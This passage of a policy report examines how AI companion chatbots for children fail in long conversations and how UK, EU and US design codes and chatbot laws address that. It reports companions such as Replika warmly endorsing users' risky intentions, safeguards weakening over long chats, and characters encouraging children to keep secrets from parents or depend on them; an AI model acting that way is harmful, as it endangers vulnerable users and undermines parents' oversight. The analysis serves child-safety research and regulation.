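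The timing of flags within a day's chat is weak evidence of escalation. On average, the first flag came 13% to 46% of the way through, depending on the day and the group of users, and the last came 51% to 93% through. Deng and colleagues take this to mean that risk tends to emerge after some relationship has built up, but flags scattered at random would produce much the same figures. If a chat had three randomly placed flags, the first would fall on average a quarter of the way through and the last three quarters.

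Harassment fell from about 8.0% of exchanges on the first day to 3.8% on the seventh, and violence fell from 11.6% to 8.8%. Flags for self-harm, sex and hate stayed below 0.5% and showed no significant trend. These results are evidence against the idea that use of a companion always gets riskier from day to day, but they don't prove that the characters became safer, because users may have tired of fight scenes.

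The number of flags was also a poor guide to who was vulnerable. Users with low scores for depression, loneliness and anxiety had flags in 24.1% of their exchanges, about twice the rate of any other group. In a group of ten mildly distressed users, symptoms of depression fell during the week of chatting and rose again afterwards. The evidence for the later rise is weak, because Deng and colleagues report a p-value of 0.040, but their test statistic (Z = 1.05) corresponds to about 0.29.

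### Replika's agreeable replies

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the commercial companion app Replika with nine simulated users. These users had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or an attachment to the incel movement, an online subculture hostile to women. A language model played each user in 40 friendly exchanges, then in risky scenarios of up to 15 turns. Another model labelled the 1,674 resulting exchanges.

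The model judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. The rate in the risky scenarios was probably higher, because the total must include the friendly opening chats. Nine users in nine scenarios of 15 turns could produce only 1,215 exchanges, fewer than the total. The labels are also rough. They agreed with a human's in 86.8% of a sample, but a judge that called every reply harmless would agree about 85% of the time if people found harm about as often as the model did.

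How the harm arises is clearer than how often it occurs. Replika supported the user or echoed what the user had said in 90.9% of its replies, and set a boundary or rejected something in only 1.4%. When a simulated user announced a risky intention, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. In most cases, Replika did harm by warmly supporting the intention, not by being hostile or crude.

Two scenarios resemble the pressures on Bracken. Replika's replies were harmful 43.8% of the time when users with an eating disorder wanted to keep it secret, and 46.9% of the time when users with depression talked of withdrawing from other people. Each percentage is based on only about 30 replies. Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI and found a higher overall rate of harmful replies than Replika's, 35.7% of 1,586.

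These results are good evidence of sycophancy in companions but not of escalation, because they give rates for whole scenarios and don't compare early replies with late ones. A companion that agreed with almost everything from the first turn could produce the same results as one that became more agreeable over time.

Neither study can show how often a companion harms a child. Every real participant was an adult who already used companions, and Deng and colleagues excluded people with serious mental health conditions. The Replika accounts were in boyfriend or girlfriend mode and belonged to simulated users in severe difficulty. A child may believe more of what a character says, and may ask for things that no adult would, such as help hiding a broken bowl. These differences could raise or lower the risk, and data from adults can't show which.

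### Company admissions and court cases

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises weighed heavily on it. The company promised to strengthen safeguards in long conversations, study how to keep them working across conversations, introduce parental controls, and strengthen protections for teenagers.

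OpenAI has since said that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. In May 2026 it described "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one chat to another. With OpenAI's latest changes, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant in tests spanning several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These are relative gains on the company's own tests, which cover acute danger and don't measure whether a companion character, such as a fox, will keep a child's secret.

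Several families have sued AI companies after a death. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports that Maria and Matt Raine, a California couple, say ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long chats, but this doesn't establish that they weakened in Adam's chats or that ChatGPT caused his death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that in December 2026, families suing the company in San Francisco were still waiting to learn whether it could be held legally responsible.

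Megan Garcia's case concerns a companion in the strict sense. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after conversations with a character on Character.AI. Straight Arrow reports that the character had told him his family didn't understand him. In January 2026, Garcia became the first person to settle with a chatbot platform. The case ended without a verdict, so it did not establish whether the character caused his death or whether its behaviour had changed during their conversations.

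On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed eight separate suits in their own courts, using the same lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

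*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and reminds users to take breaks. OpenAI added that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is reassuring about typical use, but a small number of teenagers could still be talking for hours, and OpenAI itself expects its safeguards to be less reliable in conversations that long.

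Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. This is the allegation closest to Bracken's rule. The state has yet to prove it in court, but New York has already banned companion chatbots from encouraging under-18s to keep secrets (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

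## What children's design codes require

New York's ban on encouraging secrecy is a content rule, because it limits what a chatbot may output. A children's design code places duties on how a company builds a service, and those duties apply before any child comes to harm. The company behind Bracken the fox would break a content rule once the fox promised Maya that it wouldn't tell her mother about the broken bowl. It could break a design code earlier, by launching Bracken without asking whether the fox might make such a promise.

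A character card is a design choice, so children's design codes could in principle stop a company from relying on one for safety. That depends on whether the company must show how its companion behaves in a long conversation or can comply by choosing the right settings.

### The UK code

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has expected companies to conform to its Age Appropriate Design Code since September 2021. According to the ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022), the code's 15 standards explain how data protection law applies to children and do not create new law. The ICO and the courts must take the standards into account, and a company that ignores them will find it harder to show that it obeys the law. Serious breaches of data protection law carry fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

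The code applies to online services, including apps and connected toys, that process personal data and that under-18s in the UK are more likely than not to use. It exempts counselling services but not general wellbeing apps, so the company couldn't easily avoid it by describing Bracken as emotional support. An app for adults falls outside the code if it keeps children out. If many children use it anyway, the company must either follow the code or reconsider its age checks.

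The first standard makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in design. A company may still pursue profit, but it has to give the child's interests that weight when the two conflict. The standard is too broad to check on its own, and it affects practice mostly through the other standards.

For a companion, the most important of these is the data protection impact assessment. Before launch, a company must write an assessment of the risks its use of children's data poses to them. The ICO lists harms to consider, including sexual exploitation, compulsive use, encouragement of risky behaviour and the undermining of parental authority. A fox companion that helps a nine-year-old hide things from her mother is an example of the last. If the company finds a high risk that it isn't reducing, it must consult the ICO before going ahead.

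The standard on age-appropriate application requires companies either to establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risk or to give every user a child's protections. Bracken's company made the app for nine-year-olds, so it can simply give everyone those protections.

Companies also must not use children's data in ways that are obviously harmful to their wellbeing or that evidence has shown to be so. Where official advice calls for precaution, companies must act on it without waiting for proof of harm. According to the ICO, features that use personal data to make it hard for a child to stop using a service are likely to be unlawful. If Bracken used its memory of Maya's lonely lunchtimes to keep her talking at bedtime, the company would struggle to defend it.

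Privacy settings must default to the most protective option, and the child has to switch on any optional personalisation. Bracken's daily summaries look optional, because Bracken can chat without remembering the previous day. The company might reply that memory is essential to a friend, but the ICO has said it will look very carefully at such claims. The setting also matters for safety, because with memory off, a note that Bracken and Maya keep den secrets would never reach the next day's context.

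The standard on nudging bars only designs that lead children to give up unnecessary data or weaken their privacy protections, including designs that exploit a need for affirmation. Bracken therefore couldn't coax Maya into turning its memory on, but this standard wouldn't prevent it from coaxing her into keeping a secret. Another standard requires connected toys to include effective tools for conforming to the code. If two sisters shared a talking Bracken toy, this might mean separate profiles, which the ICO suggests a device could tell apart by voice.

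A less obvious standard, which may be the most useful for companions, requires a company to keep its own published promises. If it advertises content as suitable for a certain age, it needs systems to ensure that it is. Suppose Bracken's app store page promises that the fox never keeps secrets from parents. If the company has no adequate way of keeping that promise, its collection of Maya's data may be unfair and therefore unlawful. The standard's weakness is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

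### How far the UK code reaches conversation

All these duties depend on personal data, and the ICO says it "does not regulate content". In a companion, however, data and conversation are hard to separate. Maya's message about the bowl, the day's summary and anything the company infers about her are all personal data, and the model uses them to produce its replies.

The ICO also holds companies responsible for content they serve to a child based on that child's data. It was thinking of recommended videos and posts, but a reply generated from a child's own words seems at least as closely connected to the child's data. The argument is weaker for a reply that has little to do with the particular child. If Bracken gave every child the same dangerous advice about climbing trees, data protection law would be poorly suited to dealing with it.

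Recent changes have not removed this limit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a duty to consider "children's higher protection matters" when a company chooses its data protection measures. These matters include how best to protect and support children who use a service and how their needs differ with age. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office updated data protection by design and by default guidance*, the ICO added a section on this duty to its guidance in February 2026. The ICO's *Using children's information* says that a company already following the design code is likely to comply, so the duty may change little for Bracken. The ICO updated its guidance on children's data again in May, but Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the ICO has yet to revise the design code. Any revision must go before Parliament.

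A separate code on AI might come closer to covering conversation. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports that, since 12 May 2026, the ICO has had a legal duty to write one that includes guidance on children's data. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) advises both developers and organisations that buy AI tools from others to prepare. Later that month, an ICO official expressed interest in how chatbots collect and use individual users' data over time, according to Brandstätter's *Personalization of AI chatbots becoming focus of UK data watchdog, official says* (2026). That description fits Bracken's memory well, but it concerns what the fox stores about Maya more than how it answers her.

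### The 5Rights code, stage by stage

In March 2025, the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, published the *Children & AI Design Code*, a voluntary code that covers AI systems directly, whether or not the problem involves personal data. It applies from a system's first plans to its withdrawal. At each stage, the developer checks the system against nine criteria, such as safety, fairness and reliability, and fixes and records whatever falls short. Senior leaders must approve the main decisions.

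The last column of this table applies each stage to Bracken.

| Stage | What the developer must do | What this could mean for Bracken |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Name a responsible leader, find the right experts and set aside enough time and money | Involve someone who knows how nine-year-olds talk about secrets |
| Intentions | State exactly what the system is for and identify the risks | Decide whether the fox is a playmate or a confidant |
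| Data | Audit the data, including the data behind any bought-in model | Ask the model's supplier how it has addressed risks to children |
| Development | Test the system's instructions, change them and test again | Try the card in many chats like Maya's |
| Deployment | Report test results, remaining risks and disagreements before launch | Tell the company's leaders how often the fox promised secrecy |
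| Monitoring | Look for unexpected harm, log incidents and practise the response | Review real chats and be able to switch the fox off |
| Transparency | Explain risks and safeguards to children and outsiders | Tell parents that the fox may break its own rules |
| Reports and redress | Take complaints from children and adults, with or without an account | Give Maya's mother a way to report the promise |
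| Retirement | Decide in advance when to withdraw the system and assess the effect on children | Plan how to tell Maya that her friend is going away |

Companies must meet the same requirements whatever their size. A start-up that cannot meet the code has to narrow its product so that it doesn't affect children, or not build it. Companies also cannot leave safety to parents.

Several parts of the code are relevant to long conversations. To count as reliable, a system must stay robust over time, including in unexpected conditions. Developers must consider children who do something "predictable but unwanted", as Maya did in her sixth message. The code also recommends testing with avatars that imitate children, since this exposes no real child to harm.

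A note on self-learning systems requires developers to anticipate loops in which a system's outputs shape what it does later and push a child towards more extreme material. 5Rights gives the example of a recommendation feed. The same concern applies to a companion, whose earlier replies can influence its next one.

A company that tested Bracken only on single questions would fall short of this code on any fair reading. To comply, it would need to run long conversations, record the failures, change the design, test again and keep checking after launch. But the code doesn't specify a maximum failure rate, how long the test conversations should be or how many tests to run. It requires only that the company reduce the remaining risks to a "manageable level" before launch. If Bracken promised secrecy in 5% of chats like Maya's, the company's leaders could sign a document calling that manageable.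 A single limit would hardly suit a code whose examples range from waterslides to chemotherapy, but without one, the code leaves a great deal to the company's judgement.

### The EU guidelines on minors

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission uses these non-binding guidelines to judge whether a platform gives minors the high level of privacy, safety and security that the Act requires.

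Children's design codes ask platforms not to turn on AI features such as chatbots automatically and not to entice children to use them. Children should be able to turn the features off easily, and warnings should make clear that a chatbot differs from a person and can be wrong. The features should also be safe for children and suit their stage of development.

If a video platform added Bracken the fox as a chat feature, an inspector could check most of the guidelines' requirements in a few minutes. Bracken should stay off until a child chooses it, show a visible warning, and be easy to turn off. But Bracken can still promise Maya secrecy even if she knows it is a computer program. Only the requirement that the feature be safe addresses that promise, and the guidelines set no test for safety.

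The guidelines probably don't cover Bracken's app. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and makes it available to the public, but Bracken talks privately to one child. A service like Character.AI, where users publish characters for others, fits the definition better. The guidelines also exempt most small companies. *What the companion chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026 require* covers the proposed EU KIDS Act and the statutes written specifically for chatbots.

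### California's code in the courts

California's legislature unanimously passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the Act took effect, and the courts have blocked parts of it ever since.

The Act's impact assessment was the first major part to fail in court. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it probably violated the right to free speech because companies would have to give opinions on the risks of content. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided on 12 March 2026, the same judges kept the block on the Act's limits on using children's data and its ban on dark patterns, which are interfaces that undermine a user's choices. They lifted the block on the Act as a whole and on the duty to estimate users' ages or treat everyone as a child.

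The case then returned to the district court, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, says the ruling revives the duty to give children the most protective privacy settings by default. But the firm warned that the Act might stay unenforceable for some time if NetChoice renewed its challenge, because California had agreed to a temporary pause when NetChoice did so before. By NetChoice's count, five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked.

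The judges blocked the data and dark-pattern provisions because terms such as "best interests" and "materially detrimental" were probably too vague. They accepted that "best interests" has a clear meaning in a custody case, where a court studies the facts of one child's life, but a company would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its product. It would also have to guess whether material harm includes lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings, and could face penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child for an intentional violation.

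Bracken shows why this is difficult. Refusing to keep the secret might hurt Maya's feelings this afternoon, but promising to keep it might teach her to hide something more serious next year. Most adults would refuse, but the Act's wording gives the company no way to compare the two harms.

EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, from a privacy group that welcomed the ruling, replies that the legislature could delete the vague words and keep the substance. It adds that newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina don't use those words. Deleting them may well solve the constitutional problem, but it wouldn't give companies a measurable limit on how often a fox character may break its rules.

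For now, Bracken's company could meet the age and default-setting duties by treating all its users as children and choosing protective privacy settings. California can't require the company to assess the risk that the fox will promise secrecy. A toy version might avoid even those duties, because the Act exempts physical products.

### Inspecting a feature and testing behaviour

The duties that have fared best in California are mostly ones an inspector can check by looking at the product. A default setting, for example, is stable. If Bracken's memory is off when one child installs the app, it will be off for the next child who installs the same version, and an emotional conversation won't turn it on.

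Bracken's refusal to keep secrets is a behaviour, so an inspector can't confirm it by checking any single part of the product. The inspector can read the rule on the card, but the model may follow it when replying to Maya's first message and break it when replying to her sixth. Its replies also vary by chance. If Bracken breaks the rule in one of every 100 chats like Maya's, someone who tries 20 such chats has an 82% chance ($0.99^{20}$) of seeing no failure. The rule on the card shows that the company thought about secrecy, but it is very weak evidence of what Bracken will do.

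All the codes contain duties of the first kind, such as protective defaults, age checks and warnings. The UK and 5Rights codes also contain wording that already covers behaviour. A UK company must consider in its impact assessment whether its use of data could "cause, permit or contribute to" a harm, and how likely and severe that harm would be. This duty is not limited to the first few messages of a conversation. OpenAI has admitted that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a company can hardly call the problem unforeseeable.

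The duty to reassess suits companions less well. In the UK, a company must carry out a new assessment when it plans a significant change to how it processes data, and outside events such as a new public concern may prompt a review. But Bracken can change between four and five o'clock without the company changing anything. Even rewriting the card might not trigger a new assessment, since the app would process the same data in the same way. Yet Park and colleagues found that rewording a personality prompt could change how often an attack succeeded. The 5Rights code handles this better because it requires monitoring throughout a system's life, and developers are expected to return to earlier stages as the design changes. But a company could still meet the monitoring duty with a monthly average across all chats, which might hide failures that occur mainly late in long ones.

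### Whether enforcement would be enough

Supporters of the UK code think regulators mainly need to enforce it. The 5Rights Foundation's *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* argues that the existing standards can protect children if companies apply all 15 and the ICO stops enforcing them piecemeal. The charity points out that the ICO has yet to confirm any service as fully compliant.

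There is a good case that existing rules can address much of what makes a companion risky. Without a new law, proper enforcement could make companies switch off unnecessary memory, stop characters from using a child's confidences to hold her attention, and keep their promises to parents. It could also catch a company that had never considered whether its product might undermine a parent's authority.

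Critics answer that nobody can enforce a standard consistently without a way to measure whether a product meets it. The Ninth Circuit's objection to California's wording is similar, although it rests on American constitutional law and doesn't affect the UK code. The ICO describes its standards as design principles rather than technical standards. Two competent assessors could read the same report on Bracken and disagree about whether seven-turn tests were enough or the company should have simulated a month of use. No service has earned full confirmation, which could reflect either weak enforcement or the difficulty of defining full compliance.

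The critics are right about character cards in particular. The ICO could reasonably object if Bracken's company had run no long conversations at all. If the company had run 500 long conversations and the fox had promised secrecy in ten of them, neither the UK code nor the 5Rights code would settle whether it could launch.

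## What the companion chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026 require

The companion chatbot laws deal with conversation much more directly than the design codes do. They cover what a companion tells a child, how attached it makes her, how long it talks to her, what it remembers and what happens in a crisis. The newest ones also require companies to gather evidence about safety. Like the design codes, though, they don't set a permitted failure rate, so Bracken's company couldn't use them to decide whether promising secrecy in ten of 500 long conversations is too often.

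Even a strict legal duty does little for a child in a long conversation unless it affects something that makes companion chatbots fail, such as context carried over from earlier sessions or a character that encourages the child to confide in it.

### Which laws are in force

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve American states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten give minors extra protection. New York was one of the two exceptions until it passed a second law in October.

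| Law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New York's first companion law, California's SB 243 and Hawaii's law | In force |
| Australia's online safety codes | In force since March 2026 |
| New York's October 2026 law | Signed; starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington | Passed; start during 2027 |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start on 1 July 2027 |
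| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 |
| Federal GUARD, CHATBOT, SAFE KIDS and Youth AI Privacy Acts | Bills in Congress |

California's SB 243, from 2025, requires a crisis protocol for all users. For minors, it also requires break reminders and measures against sexually explicit material (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Companion chatbots*, 2026). Governor Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026 as part of a larger package on children and technology. Its text includes time limits, parental alerts, public safety policies, risk assessments and independent audits (CalMatters, 2026).

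SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's separate duties towards users whom a company knows to be minors. The bill's main duties don't start until July 2027, but the deletion appears to have no delay. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so children in the state may have less protection for six months.

The laws also differ in what they count as a companion. Most of the twelve states cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over time, while five cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) supports the wider definition, since the risks come from the underlying model and its design, whatever the product is called. The wider definition also fits how children behave, since many talk to general assistants about personal matters.

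### Rules about replies

SB 1119 requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to stop a companion from behaving towards a child in any of 14 listed ways. The list includes encouraging self-harm. It also covers how the companion relates to the child, including simulating romantic interest, flattering her disproportionately, encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support and discouraging her from taking breaks.

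*New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a similar list in New York's law. A chatbot may not tell a child that it is alive or has human emotions, claim a personal relationship with her, or encourage her to keep secrets from her parents. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

If Bracken promised to hide the broken bowl from Maya's mother, it would probably not break any of California's 14 rules. The closest rule bars a companion from discouraging a child from sharing "health or safety concerns" with a suitable adult, and a broken bowl isn't such a concern unless Maya cut herself on it. New York's rule on secrets fits much better, although the company's lawyers could argue that Bracken only agreed to a secret Maya proposed.

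Rules about replies cover the sixth message as much as the first, but they let the company choose how to comply. The cheapest way would be to copy the 14 prohibitions onto Bracken's character card, which would make the company depend even more on persona-level safety. A court might not accept the copied list as a reasonable measure, given OpenAI's admission about long conversations.

Connecticut's law has a stricter test. Tobey and colleagues report that it forbids a company to offer minors a companion if the company could reasonably foresee that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The California Legislature (2025) passed a similar bill, AB 1064, but Newsom vetoed it and warned that it might end up banning these products for minors altogether. That fear was reasonable because a model's replies vary by chance. A companion that encourages self-harm in one conversation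 out of 100,000 is still capable of it, and its maker can foresee that. Connecticut's courts will have to decide whether "capable" covers any harmful interaction that is possible or only those that are likely.

Elsewhere, rules about replies focus on the most harmful content. Australia's codes require companion services to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children. The UK government plans to make chatbots check users' ages before enabling features designed for sexually explicit interaction, according to the law firm CMS. Critics point out that this plan would miss general companion apps that foster dependence. It would also change nothing in Maya's den, because Bracken's guard model already blocks sexual text.

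### Designs that create attachment

The EU has no legal framework specifically for companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted in May for the European Parliament's research service. The proposed KIDS Act would create one. Under Article 14, companies would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would apply to any companion or general chatbot that minors can use.

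Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her and promises to always be there. No single message looks harmful, but months of them could lead her to rely on the companion instead of on people. A judge scoring one reply at a time would miss this slow relational harm. A duty that covers the whole design is better suited to addressing it.

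A company can meet some of the requirements by changing settings and design choices that stay fixed during a conversation. SB 1119 requires it to turn off push notifications by default, so Bracken couldn't message Maya at bedtime to ask where she had gone. If a video platform or game included Bracken, the KIDS Act would bar the platform or game from turning Bracken on automatically or displaying it prominently.

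Under New York's law, the company would probably have to rewrite Bracken's character card before offering the app there, because the card describes the fox as the child's good friend, which looks like a claim to a personal relationship. An inspector could check the new wording in a minute. But the model might still call itself Maya's friend after half an hour of play, because the idea can come up in conversation even if it isn't on the card.

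The same law bans unprompted emotional questions, which could reduce the persona drift that tends to follow emotional disclosures. If Bracken never asks Maya whether she is lonely, fewer disclosures will enter its context. The ban has no effect when she raises the subject herself.

Training, which Article 14 does not expressly mention, causes part of the problem. Roeingh points out that a model can learn to be agreeable in ways that make it feel like a friend, whatever the operator intends. A small company that rents its model can rewrite the card but can't change that learned behavior.

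### Whether session limits act soon enough

By default, SB 1119 limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companions. Parents can change both limits, but only through an account linked to the child's.

The adults Deng and colleagues followed chatted for about ten minutes a day and exchanged about 24 messages and replies in that time, or 2.4 a minute. If a nine-year-old types at half that speed, she would reach her seventh turn in about six minutes and have about 73 turns in an hour.

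Many of the known failures happen earlier than that. More than a quarter of CompanionEval's dialogues had gone wrong by the seventh turn, and in Salmani and Lewis's long conversations safety had already dropped sharply by the sixth reply. Ordinary children push less hard, so they may run into trouble later, but in her sixth message Maya asked Bracken to keep the bowl secret, well before a one-hour limit would have taken effect.

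The limit does reduce accumulated risk for children who would otherwise talk for much longer. At a constant risk of 1% per turn and the same typing speed, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 52% after one hour and 77% after two. Even 52% would be far too high for a children's product, so the company would still have to make each reply safer.

A much shorter limit would make replies safer only if safety falls during a conversation and the app clears the context at each break. SB 1119 does not expressly require the app to clear it. Its ban on default memory stops a companion from using "prior conversations" in future ones, but it does not define where one conversation ends. The company might treat Maya's chats before and after tea as a single conversation, in which case the den would still be in the context when she returned.

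The law expressly lets an app store old chats so that users aged 16 and 17 can continue them, provided the company doesn't use the chats to build a lasting profile. A 17-year-old could therefore return every evening to the same conversation, even one hundreds of turns long, without ever exceeding the daily limit.

Session limits make more sense as protection against dependence and lost sleep. Even then they would affect only heavy users.

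SB 1119 also requires the app to remind the child periodically during long sessions that the companion is an AI. This rule could do more for safety within those sessions. The law only requires the company to show this notice to the child, but the company could use the same moment to repeat the rules on Bracken's card near the end of the model's context, where a short reminder largely reversed the drift that Ding and colleagues measured.

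### The memory problem

The KIDS Act would by default stop companions from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations, or conclusions drawn from it, unless safety requires it. Roeingh explains that recital 32, in the proposal's explanatory introduction, justifies this on the grounds that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns over time. SB 1119 likewise turns memory off for children unless a parent turns it on.

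Of all the duties in these laws, this one connects most clearly to how companions fail. Bracken's daily summary can carry the habit of keeping den secrets into the next day's context. Without a summary, Bracken would start the next day with only its card. It would also seem to know Maya less well, which should weaken her attachment.

But the fox would also forget warnings. Suppose Maya says on Monday that an older boy frightens her, and on Tuesday she asks whether Bracken can keep a secret. A good model has a strong reason to ask what the secret is about if Monday's message is in its context, but without that message, the question looks like the start of a game.

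Both laws make an exception for safety, so the company has three options.

| What the app keeps overnight | Maya and Bracken keep den secrets | An older boy frightens Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Forgotten | Forgotten |
| A summary of the whole day | Remembered | Remembered, if the summary includes it |
| Safety notes only | Forgotten | Remembered, if the app recognised it as a warning |

Keeping only safety notes, which resembles OpenAI's safety summaries, is the best of the three, but it depends on the app recognizing a warning sign the day it comes up. The app can fairly easily spot a remark about a frightening boy, but it may not make a note when a child mentions eating lunch alone, then a stomach ache, then not wanting to go to school, even though the three remarks together would worry a teacher.

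A filter of this sort can miss a pattern of trouble even when it notes some of the signs. As a hypothetical example, suppose a child gives one faint sign of trouble on each of five days, and the app has a 20% chance of noting each one. The app has a 67% chance of noting at least one sign, but only about a 6% chance of noting three or more, which would be enough to suggest a pattern.

Safety notes have a drawback too, because they list the most private things a child has told the app. A company could reduce this problem, and keep the notes from shaping Bracken's character, by giving them to a separate safety system instead of the fox. The fox would then need another signal that Tuesday's question was serious, such as an instruction from that system to answer it with care.

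SB 1119 comes closest to directly addressing declining safety in its rules on memory. A company that gives 16- and 17-year-olds memory by default must have "effective guardrails against the risk of degradation" of its safety measures. These can include controls that stop memory from extending earlier talk about risky topics, or "limits on multiturn conversations". The clause does not cover a nine-year-old whose parent turns memory on, although younger children seem to need the guardrails at least as much. It also does not cover degradation within one conversation when memory is off.

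The proposed Youth AI Privacy Act, a federal bill on minors' privacy, lists as a finding that extended conversations "degrade safeguards". The evidence shows this for some models and subjects, but not in general.

### Crisis response

The twelve state laws require companies to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Even when the character fails, a separate system can recognise the danger and show a helpline number.

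A single referral early in a chat does not prevent the later failures that OpenAI described. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a stronger response to repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon requires that response to draw on clinical best practice. These are probably the most useful crisis rules for long conversations because they require the response to get stronger as the danger continues.

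California's duty to alert parents is narrow. It applies when a company decides that a child poses a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. The company must then either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. If it chooses the crisis line, it doesn't have to tell a parent at that point. If it notifies a parent, it must also tell the child. It must not notify a parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, for example because her father hits her.

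If the company learns that a child has died or seriously hurt herself because of her conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companies to report every year on their crisis protocols to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports.

Crisis rules protect children from the worst outcomes but cover almost none of a companion's everyday behaviour, so they would not help with the broken bowl and aren't meant to.

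### Risk assessments and audits

Before offering a new or substantially modified companion in California, a company must assess the risks to children, summarise its test results for each harm the law covers, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. It must also publish a child safety policy that explains its safeguards. A company that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why it ran no tests of its own.

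This improves on the UK code in one respect. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what a companion does or how well it works, so a new character card could count even if the app handles data the same way. Park and colleagues' results with reworded prompts suggest a new card often should count.

The law does not specify how long the test conversations must be. KIDBench has five questions per dialogue and CompanionEval stops at seven turns, so a company could cite both without knowing how its chatbot behaves at turn 50. The harms the law covers are serious, such as physical harm and "severe" emotional harm to a reasonable child, so a company could leave promises of secrecy out of its tests and still comply.

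A company may also use a single assessment for a "comparable" set of companions. This is sensible for Bracken in two colours, but riskier for a platform with thousands of characters, because characters that look equally harmless may not be comparable, as Park and colleagues showed with their role prompts.

An independent auditor must then check the company's compliance every two years, and before any substantial modification that the company's own assessment shows to be riskier. The auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury. The state's attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report for cause, and the public gets a shorter summary. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit rules, and the one that applies depends on whether AB 1405 takes effect by January 2027. AB 1405 is probably the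 law creating a registry of AI auditors that Newsom signed a day earlier, which the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) mentions.

The audit report must describe the company's policies, controls and tests, and state whether the company followed them. An auditor could therefore approve a company that ran every test it had promised, even if the tests were poor. *What a meaningful assurance standard would require* covers what an audit should test.

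Most makers of AI companions for children will not need an audit for years. Existing companions don't need their first audit until January 2029, and companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption partly addresses the American Innovators Network's complaint to the legislature about the cost for start-ups. The Children's Advocacy Institute argued that the proposals did not go far enough, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 2023, a parallel bill. The Institute has a point about audits, because a small company that relies on a character card and another company's model may need outside checks more than a large one does.

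The KIDS Act would require companies to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, but it would exempt micro and small companies from the monitoring. Monitoring matters especially for dependence, which a company can't observe until children have used the product for a month. In July, a report for the European Commission had gone further, proposing that companies should have to prove their services safe and that children under 13 should not use companions unsupervised, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026).

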